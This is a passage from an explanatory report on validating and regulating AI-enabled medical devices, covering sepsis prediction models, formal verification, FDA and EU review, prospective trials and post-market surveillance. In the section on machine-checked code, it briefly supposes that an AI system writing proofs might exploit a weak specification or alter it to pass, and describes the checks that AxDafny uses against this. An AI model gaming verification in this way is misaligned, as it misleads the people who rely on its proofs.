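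### The updated sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, using data from 2023 to 2025. It did better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold at each one that gave 60% sensitivity:

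| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The threshold is part of the specification here, because Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. The table also shows that the two-clinic example is too simple. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's alarms were correct more often because specificity was higher there. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct.

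The 60% figure leaves out some patients. The model gives no reliable score during the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as cases that the model did not predict, its sensitivity there was

60% × 70% = 42%

This may be too harsh, because staff might recognise many of these patients on arrival without an alarm.

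The evaluation also counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it could not count a case that everyone missed. Because clinicians saw the alarms during the study, an alarm might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which could turn a false alarm into an apparent success. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

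Dutta and colleagues avoided it by running the same version silently, with no scores shown to staff, on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US. They trained the model on one definition of sepsis and compared its scores with three:

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3, used in research and to train the model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
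| SEP-1, used for hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model and the patients were the same in every row, so the differences come from the definitions and the alarm thresholds used with them. The row with the highest AUC does not have the highest share of correct alarms, because AUC does not depend on how common a condition is.

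The overall AUC also depends on which patients are included. In about two thirds of the encounters, the patient went home after an emergency visit, and many of these patients would have been easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alarms mainly for admitted patients.

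### Can specification and implementation be separated?

Some engineers would object to applying the two-link test to learned models. Training determines what a model will do and also produces the program that does it, so there may be no independent specification to compare the program with. *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, a set of course slides by El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020), even describes an AI model as "just a Specification".

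*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) makes the best argument for this view. People often use machine learning because they can't specify the right answer. A tax program that gets one person's return wrong has a bug, but developers expect a model that writes photo captions to make some mistakes. They can ask only whether the model is good enough for its purpose.

It can also be hard to trace a failure to one component. Kästner and his co-authors discuss a captioning system with three learned components, which detect objects, write candidate sentences and pick the best one. For a photograph of a teddy bear, the detector wrongly reported a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of it. When researchers corrected the detector's output, the system produced a worse caption, which included a person in glasses who was not in the picture.

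The care-management algorithm is the clearest case against the objection. Researchers could check separately that its scores matched costs and that costs did not match need. Changing only the label removed most of the bias. The two-clinic example is also straightforward, because the false assumption about how common the disease is has nothing to do with the model's internal workings.

The evidence on Epic's first model is less clear. The Michigan researchers changed the definition of sepsis, the timing and the hospital all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the drop in AUC. Dutta and colleagues used one model with several definitions, which can isolate the effect of the definition.

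The objection is strongest for models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Suppose two such models meet the same overall target, but one works poorly for patients with dark skin. Under the two-link test, this would be a specification failure, because the target demanded too little. A developer might reply that the specification was fine and that training happened to produce a bad model. Adding a target for each skin type would resolve the disagreement, because a model that missed one would then fail verification.

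The distinction between specification and implementation failures seems to hold for a model's overall performance but not for most single outputs. A missed case of sepsis is not an implementation failure if the specification allows 40% of cases to go undetected. When the specification is only a loose target for average accuracy, a model can hardly violate it, so almost every harmful error counts as a specification failure. A high share of specification failures among learned systems might therefore partly reflect how little their developers specified.

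Kästner and colleagues think the difference between learned systems and ordinary software is one of degree. Many conventional programs have vague specifications or no written ones, but engineers can usually work out a specification when they need to assign blame.

### Evidence for each link

No single kind of evidence can support both links, as the sepsis alarm shows:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
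| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out test | The model reproduces the sepsis label in similar patients (first link) | Whether the label means sepsis |
| Robustness or stress test | The model also meets stated targets for particular groups or conditions (first link) | Conditions nobody thought to test |
| Hazard analysis | The developers have found the assumptions that safety depends on (second link) | Whether those assumptions are true |
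| Silent trial at one hospital | The assumptions about patients and data hold there | How staff respond to alarms |
| Clinical trial | Patients do better with the alarm (the requirement itself) | Which link failed if they do not |

D'Amour and colleagues describe stress tests that compare a model's performance across subgroups, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it should not. For a skin cancer model, a tester could add an ink mark to a photograph and check that the diagnosis stays the same. Someone has to decide what the model ought to do before writing each test, so writing stress tests is partly a way of improving the specification.

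Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to the conditions that could cause it. Bennaceur and colleagues combine it with an automated search. Their example is a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and an ordinary braking program. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of travel, and looked for cases where the car did not brake properly. It sometimes failed for children, for people crossing from left to right and in bad weather.

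The developers then decide whether each failure happened under conditions the car should handle. If it did, they can change the system or refine the requirement. If it happened in extreme fog, they may decide that the car is not meant to drive in such fog and state that assumption explicitly. The researchers acknowledge that the method only explores conditions that someone has included in the search.

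Restating the assumptions is the riskiest of these repairs for a medical device. A firm could respond to the missing blood counts by declaring that the sepsis model is not for patients without a blood count. The safety argument would then be formally valid, but those patients would still be in the emergency department, and staff might take the lack of an alarm as reassurance.

Clinical trials are the most direct evidence, but they are rare. Dutta and colleagues note that researchers have published thousands of sepsis models but relatively few studies of whether they help patients. They found only one study suggesting that Epic's model may improve outcomes. In it, Cull and colleagues compared the periods before and after alarms began, and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital in the later period. The study was not randomised, and it identified patients from billing codes.

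Suppose, for example, that 100 patients have a sepsis code before the alarms are introduced and 20 of them die, so the odds of death are 20/80 = 0.25. Afterwards, watchful staff also diagnose 60 patients with milder sepsis who would have survived anyway. The odds fall by 43%, to 20/140 = 0.14, although the alarms have saved nobody. The real alarms may have saved lives, but the study can't establish that. A trial that randomly assigned wards to use the alarm or not, and counted deaths among all patients, would avoid this problem.

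A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each claim rests on narrower claims and eventually on evidence. For the sepsis alarm, the main claim might be that it leads to earlier treatment without distracting staff from other patients. That rests on the narrower claims that the label identifies real sepsis, the model works at this hospital, the alarm comes before doctors have acted, and nurses can cope with the false alarms. The last claim would need particularly good evidence, because Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to manage or silence about 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis occurring within 12 hours.

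Researchers have also developed templates for such arguments. *E-LENS* (2025) describes a set for machine-learning components, covering five phases from gathering requirements to deployment. A safety case can also continue after release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes an automotive system, SMIRK, whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike the training data.

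The structure of a safety case makes a missing claim easier to notice, but even a modern one could contain a number as baseless as AECL's 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25.

### Machine-checked code

AI may soon make evidence for the first link much easier to produce. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Tests can cover only a sample of inputs. Writing the proofs used to take scarce experts a long time, but AI can now do much of the work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a process in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes specifications, programs and proofs for published algorithms. On *Vero* (August 2026), a benchmark of 43 software projects, the best AI system wrote both the code and complete proofs for 27.

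Proving that the code meets its specification could have prevented two of the morphine pump's three failures. Suppose the specification forbids delivery whenever the patient has received 4 mg in the past 60 minutes, even after a battery change. A proof would then rule out both the lost dose count and the hourly reset, provided that it correctly represents what a battery change does to the pump's memory. But the pump that delivered 48 mg overnight would still meet this specification, because it has no daily limit.

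A computer could also confirm that the arithmetic behind the five-hour assumption is correct, but no proof can establish that nurses actually end infusions within five hours.

A specification can also be so weak that proving the code meets it shows very little. For example, a pump that never delivers morphine satisfies "never more than 4 mg in 60 minutes". An AI system required to produce a valid proof might exploit such a gap or alter the specification to make its task easier. *AxDafny* (2026), which presents an AI system for writing verified code, therefore includes checks for changed specifications and for proofs that succeed only through empty shortcuts.

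Specifications are hard to get right, even for experts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a bug can survive a proof if the specification is subtly wrong, and mentions a team of mathematicians who needed a month to translate the statement of one theorem into a form a computer could check. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) adds ordinary tests after the proof to catch such errors. Independent tests matter most when one AI system writes both the specification and the code, because a single misunderstanding could produce code that matches a wrong specification.

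It is also hard to specify what a learned model should do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked what the specification could be for software that distinguishes people from other objects. There is still no formula that defines sepsis in terms of a patient's recorded data. A claim that a model will detect 60% of cases at a particular hospital is about future patients, so supporting it requires data from patients.

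Proofs can still cover the ordinary software around the model. Developers could prove that the program converts temperatures correctly, attaches each score to the right patient and never displays a score when the blood count is missing. Such proofs could be valuable because ordinary software seemed to be at fault in 17 of the 40 example recalls of AI-enabled devices.

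## What regulators check before a device is sold

Regulators mostly judge a device from documents. Before a firm can sell a new infusion pump or sepsis alarm in the United States, it usually has to send the FDA a description of the device, its specification and its test results. The agency's reviewers read these documents but do not normally run the program or read its code, so the failures they can catch depend on what the documents contain. Some software never reaches them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA regulates only a subset of health care applications that use AI.

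### Comparison with an older device

In the 510(k) route, the firm compares its device with an older one, called the predicate, which must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the firm must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. According to FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI-enabled device can be equivalent to one without AI.

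This comparison can reveal a specification that is worse than the predicate's. If an older morphine pump has an hourly and a daily limit and the new one has only an hourly limit, a careful reviewer will ask why. But if the older pump has no daily limit either, the reviewer has less reason to ask. The comparison also may not reveal a change in how hospitals work. Nurses may have reliably ended infusions within five hours when the older pump went on sale, but the same specification could be dangerous on today's busier wards.

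Reviewers learn little about the code from the comparison, because two pumps with the same listed features can have quite different bugs. They rely on the firm's tests to find such bugs. They would learn that the morphine pump lost its dose count only if someone had changed the battery during a test and reported the result, or if a reviewer thought to ask for such a test.

The FDA can request clinical data for a 510(k), but firms often get clearance without a prospective study. Guidance on when to use clinical data in these submissions has been a low priority. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes it only among documents "under construction", below the two lists of guidance the agency hoped to publish that year.

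### Documents about the software

FDA guidance from 2023 describes what firms should submit about a device's software. Firms should submit more if a fault could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone. The table gives examples of what a reviewer might find in the main documents. Most of the examples are about the morphine pump.

| Document | Sign of a wrong specification | Sign of faulty code |
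| --- | --- | --- |
| Device description and intended use | The pump is for busy wards, but its designers rely on a nurse to end each infusion | None |
| Hazard analysis | Nobody considered an infusion left running overnight | Nobody planned a safeguard against lost memory |
| Software requirements specification | There is no daily limit | None, without the test results |
| Test plans and results | No test lasts longer than five hours | A test fails, or nobody tested a battery change |
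| List of known bugs that remain | A "bug" turns out to be a gap in the specification | The dose counter resets on the hour |
| Tests with users | Nurses confuse the hours and minutes fields | The screen freezes during a session |

A reviewer could notice that the daily limit was missing by reading a few lines of the specification, but only if she knew enough about how hospitals use morphine to expect one. Coding errors are harder to find this way because the firm's own tests are almost the only evidence about them. Since 2014, the FDA has also recommended that firms submit a safety case for infusion pumps, which should make an unsupported assumption about nurses easier to notice.

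Firms can also declare that they followed IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The standard, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, has three safety classes, of which class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. In every class, the firm must write down the software's requirements and test the finished software against them. For class C, it must also write a detailed design for each unit of the program.

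These steps mainly guard against implementation failures, because each one checks the software against an earlier document. The standard also offers some protection against specification failures. Firms must have a risk management process, which might identify overnight infusions as a hazard. They must also check that the software requirements are consistent with each other and cover the requirements for the device as a whole. If the pump's designers had decided on a daily limit but somebody left it out of the software specification, this check should find the omission. It would not find a limit that nobody had thought of, because the limit would be missing from both documents.

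IEC 62304 explicitly excludes validation of the finished device, even when the device is entirely software. A firm can therefore follow the standard completely and still sell a pump without a daily limit.

### The quality-system rule

The FDA's quality-system rule, which governs how firms design and make devices, covers validation. Since 2 February 2026, the rule has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, an international quality-management standard, in place of most of the agency's own text.

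Under the old text, design validation had to ensure that devices "conform to defined user needs and intended uses". Firms had to test production units in real or simulated use. ISO 13485 spreads similar duties over several clauses:

- The firm must determine what the product has to do, including anything that customers have not mentioned but that the intended use makes necessary.
- It must turn this into design inputs, which cover function, performance, usability and safety, and check that they are complete and unambiguous.
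- Verification must show that the design meets those inputs.
- Validation must show, on representative units, that the product can meet the requirements for its intended use. If the device has to connect to other devices, the firm must validate it while connected.

The duty to find needs that customers don't state directly covers the morphine pump's missing limit, since no hospital is likely to ask a pump maker for protection against an infusion that everyone forgets. The duty to validate connected devices is relevant to faults like Tandem's, in which a phone app that kept crashing drained an insulin pump's battery, but a firm would still have to think of testing the pump with a crashing app.

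As written, this rule addresses wrong specifications more directly than the rest of the US system does. One weakness in practice is that the firm decides what the intended use is and what users need, so its validation can repeat its mistakes. For example, a pump maker that wrongly assumes nurses always end infusions on time may build that assumption into the simulated ward where it tests the pump.

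The other weakness is that inspectors may not examine a firm's validation records until the pump is already in hospitals. FDA says it generally does not assess compliance with the quality-system rule when it reviews a 510(k).

The FDA published another guidance document, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the day after the new rule took effect. It covers software that firms use in their factories and quality systems, such as a program that tracks defective parts. It makes no recommendations about validating the software inside a device; the FDA still refers firms to its 2002 guidance for that. Both documents warn against relying on testing alone to show that software is fit for its intended use.

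### The draft guidance on AI-enabled software

The FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices on 7 January 2025, and it still appears to be a draft in December 2026. The agency had put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even in a final version, the recommendations would not bind firms.

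The draft asks firms to describe most of the choices that serve as a learned system's specification, including the intended users, the device's place in clinical work, the training data, the loss function and how they chose any alarm threshold. It also asks for enough detail about the model that a competent AI practitioner could build an equivalent one. With this information about a sepsis alarm like Epic's first model, a reviewer could see that the alarm used antibiotic orders as an input and billing codes as a label, and could ask whether it would warn anyone in time.

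(The FDA also asks firms to avoid a common use of the word "validation". Machine learning engineers often use it for the data on which they tune a model, whereas the agency reserves it for evidence that the finished device suits its intended use.)

For a diagnostic device, the main evidence is usually a study of its accuracy. The firm sets a performance goal in advance, and the lower end of the confidence interval should meet that goal. Suppose the goal is 80% sensitivity and the device detects 85% of cases. With 300 patients who have the disease, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 89%, so the device passes. With 100 such patients, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so the device fails.

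This protects against lucky results, but the conclusion still depends on how the study decides who has the disease. The FDA calls this method the clinical reference standard and describes it as the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition. If the firm uses billing codes for both training and testing, a larger study will only measure agreement with billing codes more precisely. The draft mentions evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, but only as something that questionnaire-like devices may need. That evidence would also be useful for any model whose label stands in for something else, such as cost for medical need.

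Reviewers following the draft could also catch a subtler problem, which the FDA illustrates with two hypothetical phone apps for detecting a skin disease. Both use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as poor quality. Suppose that 100 patients have the disease, and that the model detects it in 76 of the 80 with easy photographs and 8 of the 20 with hard ones.

| How the app treats hard photographs | Apparent sensitivity |
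| --- | --- |
| Accepts them | 84/100 = 84% |
| Rejects them, and the study leaves them out | 76/80 = 95% |
| Rejects them, and the study counts them as missed cases | 76/100 = 76% |

The FDA recommends the calculation in the last row as a check. The same adjustment lowered the updated sepsis model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

Averages can hide failures in particular groups too, so the agency wants results broken down by factors such as sex, age, race, hospital and type of equipment. But a firm needs only a reasonable number of patients from each group unless it makes a specific claim about that group. That may be too few to show reliably that the model works less well for them.

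Finally, the draft covers how people use a model's output. For software that helps doctors read scans, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. It could show that doctors misunderstand the output or trust it too much, which a test of the model alone would miss. It may still not reveal problems that arise on a real ward, where staff are tired and alarms interrupt them.

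### Updates authorised in advance

Firms may want to retrain learned models as new data arrive, and submitting every new version to the FDA would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets a firm obtain permission in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the firm will make and test each one, and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews it along with the device. The agency issued its first final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024) and a further version in August 2025. A firm does not need a new marketing application for each change its plan covers, but other changes can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

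A plan for a sepsis alarm might allow the firm to retrain the model once a year on each hospital's records. The new version would have to detect at least 60% of cases in fresh data without raising more false alarms than the old one. If it failed, the hospital would keep the old version. This is a sensible safeguard against bad updates. The FDA once attributed 79% of software recalls to changes made after release, and if that figure is still roughly right, bad updates matter a great deal.

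Comparing every version with a fixed standard prevents small losses in sensitivity from adding up. If the plan instead let each version be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 60% to 55% without breaking any rule.

A plan offers much less protection against a wrong objective. If the label is a billing code, the firm will retrain the model to predict billing codes and test it against them, and every update can pass. The alarm could even become less useful as its score improves, for example if the model learned to rely more on antibiotic orders.

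When it reviews the plan, the FDA could reduce this risk by asking for a test that does not depend on the label. Doctors might review a random sample of patients' records each year, without seeing the model's scores, and decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. The firm would have to stop updating the model if its scores matched the codes but not the doctors' findings.

Correcting a wrong label may be harder for a firm than retraining a model on it. Researchers removed most of the bias in the care-management algorithm by training it to predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone. For a regulated device, such a change would probably fall outside the plan because it alters what the score means, so the firm would need a new submission. Review is reasonable because a new label could also make the device worse. But it would delay a model that predicts the right outcome,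 while the firm could immediately release one that had only become better at predicting the wrong outcome.

### European device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies review all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs their review. Unlike the FDA in a typical 510(k), a notified body audits the firm's quality system before issuing a certificate, so it could find poor validation before patients use the device.

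EU law also requires a clinical evaluation of every device, although firms can often base it on existing data. Under guidance from 2020, the evaluation of software has three parts: the firm must show that the output is associated with the medical condition, that the software produces the output accurately, and that the output gives clinically relevant results for the intended patients and users. A model that predicted cost accurately could meet the accuracy requirement, but its maker would also have to show that cost is a good measure of illness. Reviewers who apply the EU guidance strictly are therefore unusually well placed to catch a wrong label.

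For high-risk systems, the AI Act will also require firms to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and to use data that suit the places where people will use the system. The maker of an algorithm like the one for care management would have to state its assumption that spending represents medical need, and a reviewer could then challenge that assumption. The Act also requires suitable levels of accuracy and robustness, which could expose some implementation failures.

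For most AI-enabled medical devices, these duties begin on 2 August 2028. The EU legislation that postponed them in July 2026 set an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that some medical devices may be on that list. A program that ranks emergency patients by urgency is a likely example. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, both dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

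In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then not apply to them directly, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Parliament backed such a move in March 2026. But the agreement that negotiators reached in May fully exempted only machinery, according to Mondaq, and the law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that the high-risk requirements cover AI-enabled medical devices. The Commission's proposal is part of a separate revision of device law, so legislators could still change this. Either way, in December 2026 device law applies in full and the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to any medical device.

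The delay may not give notified bodies enough time to prepare. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warns that its members may need a new official designation before they can assess devices under the AI Act. It complains that legislators added only one year after almost two had gone largely unused. If too few notified bodies are ready, firms could wait a long time for a review meant to improve safety.

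The AI Act also has a version of a change control plan. If the provider of a learning system specifies changes in advance and the original assessment covers them, they do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Wrong labels would cause the same problem as in the United States, but a reviewer would at least have the firm's written assumptions about its data.

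### Should clearance require a prospective study?

A device can pass any of these reviews without anyone having tried it on new patients and measured whether they did better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. He could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, and found only 3 evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. He attributes this to the use of predicates, to financial incentives and to the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals.

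These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many devices on the FDA's list are scanners or programs that improve images, for which a trial measuring death rates would make little sense. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of Ren and colleagues' sample, lists some kind of clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices. But a performance study usually shows that a device gives accurate results, and an accurate sepsis alarm may still sound too late to help.

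A prospective study is most useful for testing assumptions about patients and staff. Giving the morphine pump to a few ordinary wards for a month would probably show that nurses sometimes leave it running overnight. This is a stronger reason to require such studies than the association between missing validation and recalls, because differences in the types of product and manufacturer may explain much of that association.

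A study's choice of measure matters more than whether the study is prospective. A study that enrolled new patients but identified sepsis from billing codes would repeat the mistake in the model's training label. But researchers could use existing records to discover that cost was a poor measure of need, because those records also contained patients' illnesses.

Prospective studies are also poor at finding rare faults. If a coding error causes an overdose in one infusion out of 10,000, a study of 1,000 infusions has only about a 10% chance of encountering it. A study can just as easily miss a specification failure that appears only in unusual circumstances. Hazard analysis, systematic testing and formal verification are more promising ways to find rare faults.

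The main objection to requiring these studies is their cost, which depends on what they have to show. Estimating a sepsis alarm's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 patients with sepsis, if the true figure is near 60%. A standard trial would need about 6,000 patients with sepsis in each group to show that the alarm reduces their death rate from 20% to 18%. A large company could afford that for an important product, but a small firm or a university hospital might abandon a useful device. The manufacturer might also have replaced the tested model by the time the trial ended.

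The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep beneficial tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its point about patients is sound, because people can die while waiting for a device that works.

Others have asked for less review of some products. The FDA rejected a petition to partially exempt certain radiology detection software from 510(k) requirements, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that they are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.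 A hospital that builds its own model may know its patients and staff better than a manufacturer does, which should reduce some specification failures, but it may also have fewer engineers to test the code.

Time-limited clearance is a possible compromise. A firm could sell a device for, say, two years while it ran a study, and the clearance would lapse unless the results were good. Here is a simple model of the choice. Suppose that a sepsis alarm prevents 10 deaths a year if it works and causes 2 a year if it does not, because false alarms distract staff. A two-year trial always gives the right answer, and the alarm would otherwise stay in use for ten years. On average, each policy would prevent this many deaths over the ten years:

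| Policy | 70% chance that the alarm works | 40% chance that the alarm works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearance without a trial | 64 | 28 |
| Trial before sale | 56 | 32 |
| Two-year clearance during the trial | 69 | 38 |

For example, the top left figure is 10 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2) = 64. A trial before sale is better than no trial only when there is serious doubt about the device. Time-limited clearance is best in both columns.

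The model does not account for firms that might not offer a device because of the cost of a study. If the alarm has a 70% chance of working, time-limited clearance is no longer better than clearance without a trial once firms hold back more than about 7% of such devices for this reason. If the chance is 40%, the threshold is about 26%. The case for requiring studies is therefore strongest for devices that are dangerous when wrong and have doubtful benefits, and weakest for cheap, well-understood tools made by small firms.

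Time limits also work only if regulators enforce them, which could be difficult once hospitals depend on a product. European certificates already last at most five years under current device law, but a firm can renew one without running a trial of patient outcomes.

The FDA is considering a similar trade for devices that use generative AI, whose outputs are too varied to test fully in advance. It published a discussion paper in August 2026. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency may accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but it would be risky if the FDA handled monitoring as it now does for other AI-enabled devices. According to the 2025 draft, the agency generally does not require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k) unless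 the rules for that type of device call for one.

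## What surveillance after sale would need to record

Monitoring after sale can make up for weaker evidence before sale only if it detects the failures that earlier checks missed. Present systems are better at detecting crashes than wrong requirements, because a frozen infusion pump is obviously broken, while one that correctly follows a specification with no daily dose limit looks normal.

US reporting rules make the difference larger, because they apply only after a dangerous malfunction or when someone suspects that a device contributed to a death or serious injury. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage program so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Nobody reports it, because uselessness is not normally reportable. A missed diagnosis can also go unreported. If a program leaves an X-ray of a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue, the radiologist who opens it six hours later may never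 check what the program did.

Everhart and Stern, in *Post-Market Surveillance of Software Medical Devices*, compared 2,896 devices with software and 10,290 without, all authorised in the US from 2008 to 2018. In their first two years on the market, the devices with software averaged 14.5 adverse event reports each, and the others 3.5. Everhart and Stern warn that this does not show that software makes devices less safe. Users may notice a faulty display or a lost internet connection more easily than other faults, and nobody knows how many of each device are in use. The average also depends heavily on clinical chemistry devices, such as glucose monitors, because this category made up 11% of the devices with software but had more than half of the reports.

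### Missing reports and missing details

Some countries receive hardly any reports from the people who use devices. In Croatia, which has about 4 million people, health care professionals submitted 85 reports in the ten years to 2021, and never more than 17 in a year, according to *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports*. The study rated only 4 of them as excellent and 52 (61%) as "unqualified", based on how well the reporters had filled in the form.

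The FDA's MAUDE database is far larger, but its reports often lack basic details. None of the 943 reports on AI-enabled devices that Babic and colleagues examined gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% of reports on devices in general. By the paper's own counts, 610 reports (about 65%) did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, although its text gives 73%. These details matter more for a learned system because its accuracy can depend on which hospital uses it and on which patients.

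Most of the information about causes is in free text, which someone has to read. Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, started with about 515,000 MAUDE reports from 2008 to mid-2010. Experts had labelled 1,857 of them as involving health information technology. About 23,000 reports had no narrative.

They trained a language model to find the technology reports. On 741 test reports, about half of which concerned technology, it found every one and raised only 4 false alarms. The result would look less impressive on the whole database, where such reports are rare. Four false alarms among 371 other reports is a rate of 1.1%, which would mean about 5,500 false alarms among the other 513,183 reports. The share of selected reports that really concerned technology would then be

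1,857 / (1,857 + 5,500) = 25%

Reading 7,400 reports is still much better than reading 515,000. But like RecallRisk-BERT, the program would not separate wrong requirements from faulty code.

In Europe, researchers often rely on field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a safety problem and what to do about it, but these are hard to collect. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compared databases from 20 regulators and found that most did not mark which devices use AI. Approvals, adverse events and recalls were usually in separate databases, and each EU country kept its own safety records. The team tried to automate their search with language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough.

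Asking manufacturers for the missing details may not help much. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, describes researchers who asked the makers of 192 devices named in UK safety alerts for details of the safety problem and the clinical data behind each device's approval. Only four manufacturers provided this information.

### Software versions and silent updates

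An update can change how a device behaves without changing its name. A guide to coding adverse events from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026), a group of national regulators, gives an example. A program that flags chest X-rays misses pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who then needs intensive care. The manufacturer finds the problem only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. The version appears in the free text but in none of the codes assigned to the event. A researcher who counted codes therefore could not compare version 2.3 with the previous version.

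European notices should be more informative. According to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a notice gives the affected software versions, the risk and what users must do. The paper's example is a program that rules out prostate cancer on some scans. If the program began to miss more cancers with a particular scanner setting, a hospital might have to send those scans to a radiologist until the manufacturer issued a fix. Such a notice would identify both the version and the conditions under which it failed. However, Ong and colleagues found that databases vary in how well they link records to versions, and that it can be hard to tell whether evidence about an old version applies to the current one.

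Firms can also treat a fix as an enhancement, which keeps it out of the recall record. There appear to be no good estimates of how often they do this. Such silent fixes have probably become easier, because phone apps now update automatically. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) found that only 13 of 523 software recalls from 2002 to 2010 mentioned an upgrade that users could get online.

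A draft from the Global Harmonization Working Party, an international group of regulators and companies, lists a software update among the field corrective actions a manufacturer can take when a device "has or could cause a safety problem" (GHWP, 2025). This wording would help, but the firm would still decide whether an update concerned safety. A public log of every release, with a one-sentence reason for each, would leave less to the firm's judgement.

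### Causes left under investigation

A report can stay unfinished for a long time. When Kramer and colleagues searched MAUDE for security problems up to November 2011, two entries about events in early 2010 still described the complaint as under investigation. Both were filed under "computer system security", although they concerned orthopaedic implants. The only other entries in that category were a third implant report and a wheelchair report with no text. The researchers also tested the system by reporting a security flaw in a defibrillator, and the report took nine months to appear.

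Each update to a safety notice needs a link to the original notice, because the underlying problem can otherwise be missed. Ren, Baruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*, collected 956 notices from 20 countries and had 121 left after removing duplicates. They first coded 50 of the 121 as "no apparent event" because they were updates to earlier notices. When they read the 50 again, they found 52 underlying problems, 16 of which (31%) concerned software. A count based on the first codes would have missed all of these problems.

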